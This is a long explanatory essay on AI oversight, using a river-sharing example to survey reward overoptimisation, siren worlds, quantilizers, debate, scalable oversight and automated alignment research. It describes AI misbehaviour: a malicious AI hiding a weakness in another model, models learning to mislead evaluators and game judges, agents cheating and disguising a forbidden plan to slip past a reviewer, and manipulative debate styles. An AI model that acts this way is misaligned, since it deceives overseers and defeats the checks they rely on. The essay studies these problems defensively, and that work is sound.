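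The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and a review form, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a gap between the AI's ability to judge research and its ability to do it. But they acknowledge that a reviewer who rejected everything would have had the same record, because neither paper deserved to be accepted.

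That limitation also applies to the human reviewers. They showed that they could reject bad work, but not that they could recognise good work. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are too few to show how often any of this matters.

The reviewers were also unusually well prepared, because they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews of this depth take days, so reviewing the work took far less time than doing it, as Leike would predict. But the reviewers had learned how to judge the work by doing it. The farmers would have to assess work they could never have done, and the experiment doesn't show that people can do that.

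### What makes a design easy to judge

A stated test is the biggest help in judging a design, as it was with the wireless chips. One of Wentworth's commenters observes that John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing Americans on the moon without knowing anything about rockets, since everyone would see whether the astronauts landed and came home. Louis XV of France had plenty of money, but he could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way because his doctors had no standard method for testing whether a medicine worked.

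A test is more useful if the result comes quickly. Another commenter, an engineer with 45 years' experience, lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had put enormous effort into them. Some of these failures took decades to emerge. Software tests normally produce results much faster, but Leike points out that a program from an untrusted AI may be too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it. Finding a hidden flaw just by reading the code could take longer than rewriting the program from scratch.

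A design is also harder to judge when people can't judge its parts separately. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one small connector can't tell whether he was to blame, and finding out would be a separate, expensive project. The farmers' rules depend on each other in the same way. A rule to hire a contractor for repairs looks harmless, and so does a rule that lets upstream farms open their gates first. Together, the two rules let upstream farms take more water when they no longer need the other farms' help with repairs.

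Finally, judging is easier when the designer has no reason to hide flaws. Leike describes a malicious AI that plants a secret weakness in another model by manipulating the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible won't look for it. Even without malice, choosing the designs people approve of can favour flaws that people miss. If a contractor installs 500 gates and makes honest mistakes, the farmers can inspect 50 at random and get a fair idea of the rest, but if he knows in advance which 50 they will inspect, they learn almost nothing about the other 450.

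## What happens when designs are selected for approval?

People usually compare several designs and approve the one that seems best, or an AI generates thousands and shows them the one it predicts they will like most. A judge who is reliable on designs picked at random can be badly wrong about the selected one, because designs are selected partly because they are good and partly because they are overrated.

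### The best of a hundred

Suppose an AI designs 100 sets of rules for the river. Their true value to the farmers follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The farmers score each design, and each score equals the true value plus an error. The errors follow the same bell curve and are unrelated to the true values. The farmers are decent judges, since they score the better of two random designs higher 75 per cent of the time and their errors average out to zero across all the designs.

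The errors do not average out for the winner. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the middle. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of such a score that is real:

share = Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

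Here the share is one half, so the winner's true value is about 1.77 and the rest of its score is error. If the farmers' errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores 7.93, but only a tenth of that, 0.79, is true value. With these larger errors, the winning design scores more than twice as high but is worth less than half as much.

Selection still helps in both cases, since a design picked at random is worth 0 on average. Comparing more designs raises the winner's true value further, but it also widens the gap between that value and the winner's score. If judges made only errors of this kind, a wider search would lead people to expect too much of the winner, but it would not leave them worse off on average.

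### Rare but enormous mistakes

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that the farmers have a blind spot for one set of rules in a thousand, perhaps because it describes a danger in technical terms that they mistake for a benefit. This mistake adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score. The farmers' other errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before. The table shows the average true value of the winner.

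| Designs compared | Errors of 1 | Errors of 3 | Errors of 1 and rare blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.22 | About 0 |

The blind spot affects only one pair of designs in 500, so testing these farmers on random pairs would hardly reveal it. But among 10,000 designs, about ten will fall in the blind spot and one of those ten will win, so the farmers will do no better than if they had picked a design at random.

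*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If a judge's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then as people demand ever higher scores, the average true value of the designs that qualify falls back to the average for all designs. If the errors instead have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the qualifying designs rises without limit.

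Much therefore depends on how often a judge makes enormous mistakes. Kwa and his co-authors examined two reward models and found that scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring texts also found no huge rewards. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the researchers think that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

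### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an extreme case of selection for approval. A malicious AI is allowed only to propose future worlds, which people inspect and then accept or reject. The inspectors can ask many questions and follow them up, but a whole world is far too complicated to inspect fully. The AI can therefore design a world that passes every check but contains terrible suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a siren world. It might even seem slightly wrong at first, so that an inspector looks deeper, finds a satisfying answer to each doubt, and feels she is learning what she truly values.

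Armstrong then argues that the problem can arise without an AI designer. A siren world is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, so a wide enough search for the best-looking world would eventually find one. Good worlds might be more common than siren worlds, since a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the means of hiding it. But the search could also find "marketing worlds", which need not hide anything terrible but whose resources all go into impressing the inspector. For example, a world of puppets that can be made to display any emotion will look happier than a world of happy people left to themselves. Good worlds could therefore be common overall and still be outnumbered among the top candidates.

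The farmers might face a milder version of this, such as a choice between a plan to spend the budget on repairing every channel in the basin and a plan to spend it on a spotless demonstration canal beside the hall where they vote.

The danger grows with the number of designs searched. Suppose one random design in a million is good and one in a trillion is a siren. A search through a billion designs would find about 1,000 good ones and almost certainly no siren. A search through a thousand trillion would also find about 1,000 sirens, which would rank highest. Nobody knows the real proportions. An AI that learns what people approve of can also reach sirens far sooner than a random search would.

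### Searching less hard

Armstrong suggests weaker searches, such as taking the first acceptable world or picking at random among the acceptable ones. He also suggests choosing only between a few realistic options. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions allow about 33.6 million combinations, which is probably too few to include a siren if none of the options was designed to win approval. The farmers' decisions could include whether to keep the yearly meeting and whether to automate each main gate.

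Picking at random among acceptable designs can still go wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* models this procedure and shows that, when errors are heavy-tailed, it fails if the standard for "acceptable" is very high. If the standard is low, the farmers will mostly get mediocre designs.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a weaker search with a guarantee, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because nobody told it to avoid one. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each design under some trusted process, such as a committee of farmers. It ranks these designs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities:

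Q(x) = γ(x) / q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No design becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the committee. If harm cannot be negative, it follows that

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under γ) / q

For example, if one committee plan in a million is a siren and q is 1/100, the chance of choosing a siren is at most one in 10,000. In the blind-spot example, picking from the top tenth gives an average true value of about 1.2, no matter how many designs the AI examines. That is much better than the 0 from taking the best of 10,000, but less than half of the 2.72 the farmers could have had without blind spots.

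They also have to choose q without knowing how common their blind spots are. If they had picked from the top thousandth in this example, every candidate would have hit the blind spot, and the benefit would be gone. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the committee's plans. If one in a hundred is disastrous, then with a q of 1/100, every plan the quantilizer picks from could be disastrous. The quantilizer also cannot choose a scheme that the committee would never have proposed, because that scheme has a probability of zero under γ, so the farmers would lose the unfamiliar designs that made them turn to an AI.

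### What happens to trained judges

The best-known measurements of over-selection come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 studied how true quality changes as an AI gets higher scores from a reward model. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models' scores to select answers, either by taking the highest-scoring of n answers or by training a language model to score well.

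The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the researchers took the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would otherwise have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers found this formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

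The errors in the farmers' bell curve could not cause such a fall, because true value always rises with them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on unusual answers. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in its training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favours answers that are far too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train no separate reward model.

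More recent work explains how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of human judgement behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem much like the choice among the farmers' 100 designs. People who make M comparisons see at most 2M answers and know nothing about the quality of the rest, so they cannot expect to do better than the best answer they have seen. This leads to a limit on the average gain in true quality:

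gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for selection, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Because of the square root and the logarithm, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If it grew exactly as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise it by only 41 per cent.

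They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest of their three reward models, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a linear function of M explained 57.1 per cent. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. By this reasoning, 200 comparisons from the farmers would support only a modest search. An AI that used a model of their tastes to search millions of designs would mostly exploit the model's errors.

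In both studies, another AI stood in for human judges. The measured loss therefore comes from imitating the judge badly, and any mistakes by human judges would add to it.

### Bringing in a fresh judge

Gao and colleagues recommend collecting new human feedback as training goes on and using it to train a new reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, spreading the same amount of selection over k rounds raises the final score by βd log k. This reduces the loss from unusual answers but not from ordinary errors.

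In the example with 100 designs, if a second group of farmers with different errors scored only the winner, their score would average 1.77, compared with 3.55 from the first group. This would correct the first group's optimism but wouldn't find a better design. If both groups scored all 100 designs and the farmers averaged the scores, the winner's true value would average 2.05 instead of 1.77. That takes twice the work, and it helps less if the groups make the same errors.

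A more capable judge may have fewer weaknesses to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), language models trained against a small AI judge learned to get high scores with very long replies, needless questions and repetition. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training, partly because of the cost. Besides being stronger, Opus 4.5 had the advantage that the models had not been trained to raise its scores, and it would lose that advantage if the researchers began using it in training.

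### Winning over people

Human judges also have habits that selection can exploit. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on a stand-in for human approval made its wrong answers more convincing. For programming tasks, the researchers first watched how people judged programs and found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, whereas its earlier wrong programs typically failed the first one. The programs also became harder to read, which made the evaluators depend more on their tests.

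The evaluators were fooled more often even though they spent slightly longer on each program. But the critique in ICLR Blogposts also covers this set-up, so the result may be weak evidence about normal training. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen replied that the set-up was realistic, but the commenter disagrees.

Researchers can also study the problem by giving a judge a known flaw. In one test from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The AI judge gives a reply +1 for supporting the user's belief, 0 for a polite correction and −1 for an insult. This judge rewards falsehood only when users are wrong, which is when they most need the AI. When users are right, agreeing with them is also correct, so the flaw would do no damage.

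The evidence that current AI systems can change people's minds is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. After the debaters had practised with the same AI in two four-hour sessions, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

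The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups, the number of claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

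These were mostly conversations about political opinions, so they do not show that an AI could persuade an engineer to accept a faulty gate. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. But an AI whose designs go ahead only if people approve them would also benefit from being persuasive. If it presented its own plan at the farmers' meeting, it could answer each objection with a dozen factual claims, and few farmers would know which ones to doubt.

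### Penalising persuasion

The farmers could try to limit the AI's influence by restricting the length and speed of its messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. However, people also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. With the same limit, the farmers would lose some of the explanation they need to understand an unfamiliar gate.

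They could instead wait before voting. Among participants contacted again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the human persuaders' effect had also fallen, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so a long delay may weaken the influence of honest advisers too. A basin facing a drought may also not be able to wait that long.

Developers can also penalise signs of persuasion during training, but the AI may find other ways to impress. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, adding a reward term based on length led to new ways of gaming the reward. Correcting for length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A broader penalty on changing people's minds would also punish an AI for correctly explaining that the farmers' favourite plan will fail.

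### Rewarding the steps

The farmers could instead reward the AI for each step of its work and give it no reward for an impressive final presentation. They might check that it measured the river in a dry year, asked the lowest farms what they need, and reported the simulations that went badly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from those that score an agent's actions directly, as when people train an AI to imitate humans. It gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Someone would have to find that amount, as they would the quantilizer's q.

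Judging steps takes more work than judging a result. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and the farmers spend three minutes on each, they need 50 hours. They must also know what a good step looks like, which is hard when the AI uses an unfamiliar method. If they reject steps they don't understand, they will push it towards methods that people already use. The AI can also learn to produce steps that merely look careful if the farmers accept them, so that steps are selected for approval just as whole designs were. Even if the farmers check every step honestly, they can still miss how the steps combine, as with the contractor's repairs and the upstream gates, which looked harmless until somebody considered them together.

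## Can AI assistance let people judge what they could not judge alone?

Farmers who can't check a thousand steps, or see how the steps combine, could ask other AI systems for help. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because human supervision would grow along with the abilities of the systems being supervised. Together, the farmers and their AI helpers would only have to notice when a design is worse than it looks, so the farmers would not have to understand the automatic gates as well as the designer does.

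### Splitting the judgement into parts

Jan Leike and five co-authors proposed a method called recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They list several reasons why people may be unable to judge an outcome directly. An outcome may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network, or its effects may arrive late, like those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Rules for sharing a river are somewhat complex, and their effects arrive late.

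The method starts with tasks that people can judge alone. People first train a simple assistant on their own feedback, using a reward model as in RLHF. They then use that assistant to help them judge the work of a more capable agent, and train the agent on those judgements. This second agent helps them judge a third. At every level, the assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps people to judge. For example, if a person were training an AI to write fantasy novels, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the book. The person would then not have to read a whole novel before giving each piece of feedback.

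The farmers could train three AI helpers. One forecasts how much water will reach each farm, and the farmers check its forecasts against the records of past years. Another estimates running costs, which they compare with old repair bills. A third lists the water rights that a rule would change, and a lawyer grades a sample of its work. When the designer proposes the automatic gates, each helper writes a page about the design. The farmers read all three pages and score the design, and the designer trains on such scores. The farmers still decide what counts as a good result, without having to simulate the river themselves.

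However, none of the three pages mentions cooperation. Leike and his co-authors warn that the breakdown has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent could propose the list of things to assess while another looks for omissions. The second agent might add the yearly meeting, but nobody can prove that a list is complete, and the farmers must still see why the addition matters.

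Mistakes could also build up from one level to the next. If each level introduced a serious mistake 5 per cent of the time and nothing corrected it, the chance of a sound result after ten levels would be only about 60 per cent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether mistakes would build up. Groups of assistants, or assistants trained to look for errors, might reduce the mistakes instead of passing them on.

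Iterated amplification also splits a task into parts, but people use the assistants to produce answers as well as to judge them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives designing a transit system as an example of a task too large for a person to demonstrate or score. In its method, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, sends these to copies of an AI, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI then learns to give that answer in one step. At first the AI answers at random and learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. As it improves, the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions, and the AI learns from those answers too.

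If a farmer splits a question into three, and the copies keep splitting the parts the same way through ten levels, the final answer depends on 59,049 small answers. The trained AI does not have to repeat all the splitting and may reach the answer by a different method.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of examples when it learned from correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, so the experiments give no evidence that people can break up a question about economic policy or water rights.

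They also point out that the method has no outside measure of a good answer. The way the person combines the replies implicitly defines what counts as good, and this usually involves value judgements as well as facts. The farmers' values would therefore enter the system through the questions they ask and the weight they give each reply. If no farmer asks about relations between neighbours, the AI will learn not to ask about them either.

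### Setting one AI against another

An AI can write a critique of a design without a complete list of its parts, and people can read the critique before they decide. This could save the farmers a lot of searching, but they would still have to tell which criticisms matter. The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues tested on research papers raised many of the experts' objections but buried them among minor complaints. A critic rewarded for finding faults may also exaggerate them, and the designer has no chance to reply.

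Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A person then picks the winner, which receives the reward. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

A debate can also narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a long program. One AI writes it, and another claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second objects to one step, and they end up disagreeing over which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

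A debate about the river might start with whether the lowest farms will get enough water in a dry year and end with whether gate 14 can close fully when the channel is full of silt. A farmer can walk down to the gate and test that. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims, through six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the lowest level, but the judge has to check only one of them.

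In theory, a debate between perfect debaters lets a judge who can do only quick checks settle any question in a class that computer scientists call PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the 2018 paper had only a basic experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal.

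### Testing with an answer key

To test whether AI assistance works, researchers need a judge who doesn't know the answer and someone who does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a task that is easy for an expert to assess but hard for other people. Non-experts judge the work with and without AI help, and the researchers compare both sets of verdicts with the expert's. Researchers can also use finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen in training. These tests measure the human and AI as a team, and *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues) argues that AI evaluation in general should concentrate on such teams.

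Early results on debate were encouraging. Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton each led a study in 2024, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count both as positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. Most of this work used language models as both debaters and judges. Models cost less than human judges, but different tricks may mislead them.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges with debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who had not read the stories, read six speeches, said who was guilty, and earned a bonus if they were right.

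In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style. Some speeches were longer, some used professional-sounding jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some exploited people's tendency to hold on to whatever they hear first. The researchers rewrote speeches accusing the guilty suspect as often as speeches accusing the innocent one. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles were all between 7 and 11 points, but none was reliable on its own.

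The set-up favoured the manipulators in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not tell the judge that the other side was hiding behind jargon. In a real debate it could, and if both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel. The study also did not compare judges who read a debate with judges who had no help from one, so debate may still be better than nothing. But when the verdict is the reward in training, a debater will learn a style that wins a few more debates regardless of the truth.

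### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a judge with no such weaknesses can decide wrongly if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose an AI claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

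The dishonest debater now splits its claim into ten, saying that there is no factor in the first tenth of the numbers up to the square root, none in the second tenth, and so on. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it challenges the wrong one, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. With ten claims in each of six rounds, guessing would find the flaw once in a million debates.

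This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it had come up in experiments without anyone planning it. The same problem could arise with the gates. A simple water balance might show that some farm must flood in a very wet spring, without showing which of the countless sequences of gate movements would flood it.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules of this kind, under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters lose the advantage of developing only the part in dispute.

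Prover–estimator debate keeps that advantage by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover makes an argument, and the estimator only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
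3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these do not fit its earlier figure, the prover gains when it predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses when it got the direction wrong.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that claim. In the last round, a person's answer replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator can judge the main claim almost certainly false and still give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because one of the ten ranges contains a factor. To gain much, the prover would have to pick that range, where the estimate is badly wrong, but it can't find it either. It will usually pick a range without a factor, where the estimator is off by only 0.1, and in the next round the error shrinks to about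 0.01. A dishonest prover can therefore no longer win just because nobody, including the prover, can find the flaw in its argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee with two parts. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator can on average keep the prover's gains low, without using much more computing than the prover does. An honest prover can win with a true claim, but only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up and its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

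chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

and a small ρ makes an argument stable. Suppose that eight of twelve river gauges show enough water for the lowest farms, and the farmers go by the majority. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, which gives a ρ of 4. If each gauge has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, so the same small doubts add up to as much as 10 per cent.

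A true claim can therefore lose if every argument for it is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish such an argument from a false one, and rejecting both is safer. Under these rules, the farmers would turn down some good designs.

The estimator's work also grows very fast with q, the number of smaller claims in each round. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few parts at a time.

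The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still end with the wrong winner. It also assumes that training finds each side's best strategy and that the person answers the last small question correctly. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, whose definition of stability did not work. The paper trains no language models, and how well the method works with real ones is not yet known.

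### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training relies on a model to outperform its supervisor, rather than helping the supervisor judge better. A weak supervisor labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on the labels. If the stronger model already knows enough about the subject to pick up what the supervisor was trying to teach, it can become more accurate than the labels. Researchers usually test this with a small AI model in place of the human supervisor.

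They measure success by the share of the gap between teacher and student that the training closes, a measure that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 80 per cent, and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

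Better teachers can help further. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained several weak models only on material of human-level difficulty and combined their predictions one fragment of text at a time. They report that a strong student model taught by this combination improved significantly, including on data unlike its training data.

How much a student can improve on its teacher probably depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If tired farmers mislabel designs at random, the student has no pattern to copy, and the errors may average out. But a capable student can easily learn to overlook cooperation if every farmer does. It might even predict how the gates will affect the yearly meeting and still predict that the farmers will approve. Getting a model to report the information it has learned, instead of what people would believe, is a separate problem called eliciting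 latent knowledge.

### Handing over the research itself

Anthropic has gone further and had AI systems look for ways to make other AI systems behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents read one another's results before trying again.

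The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the program calculated how far the method had moved the model from its starting score towards a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

It then combined these shares into a geometric mean by multiplying them together and taking the root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks but only 2 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 34 per cent and the geometric mean is 17 per cent. If the third does not improve, the score is zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

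Each behaviour also had one further benchmark that was hidden from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Both results suggest that several different measures of the same aim are harder to game than one.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of its lead may be luck.

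The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the methods they reported came from cheating. But the monitor that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it may share blind spots with the agents it checked.

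In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. This is a promising sign that an AI can help correct a stronger one when it has a good score to optimise.

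The agents had a good measure of success, which the farmers lack. Before the agents began, people had already decided which ten behaviours were bad and built several tests for each. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they warn that a method may damage abilities nobody measured.

### When there is no answer key

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think such successes may not carry over to the tasks that matter most. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph shows a bus, which people can do without being able to define one. On others, people make systematic errors, so asking more people does not correct them. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI is safe to release. Deciding whether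 to adopt the automatic gates looks like another.

They doubt that recursive reward modelling, amplification or debate can yet handle such tasks. When people split up a hard judgement, some parts will still be judgements on which experts disagree. Splitting helps only if those parts are easier to get right than the whole, and nobody knows how often they are.

People also have to combine the answers to the separate parts. Suppose ten AI helpers each report that the gates are safe, and each is wrong one time in ten when it says so. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong once in ten billion times. If all ten used the same faulty model of the river, they could all be wrong one time in ten. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share errors, because they share their training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine evidence that is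 correlated in this way.

Physicists corrected their mistake about the aether, a substance most of them once believed carried light, because later experiments showed they were wrong. People who release a dangerous AI may not get the chance to correct their mistake. The farmers might get that chance, but only after a generation.

All the experiments with assisted judges, weak teachers and automated researchers rely on ground truth, an independent answer to compare the result with. Liu and colleagues knew who had committed the crimes. Researchers need correct labels to find the ceiling used to measure weak-to-strong training. For a goal that nobody can specify, there is no such answer to check against. The farmers don't know what the right judgement is, so they can't calculate how much of their error their helpers have corrected.

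How much this matters depends on which part of the decision they need help with. How the gates will affect cooperation is a question of fact, although nobody will know the answer for decades. One helper can collect cases like Ostrom's from Nepal, and another can challenge the comparison. Evidence from debates about known facts gives some reason to expect better forecasts as a result. That reason is weaker here than for questions like those in the experiments, because nobody can check the forecasts in time to retrain the helpers.

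The farmers may be able to say whether cooperation is one of their aims as soon as somebody asks. Critiques and debates seem most useful here, because an AI arguing against the gates has a strong reason to bring up the meeting that its opponent left out. But that AI also has a reason to play up a concern that nobody had, and the detective stories give reason to fear that some farmers would adopt the concern because it was well put.

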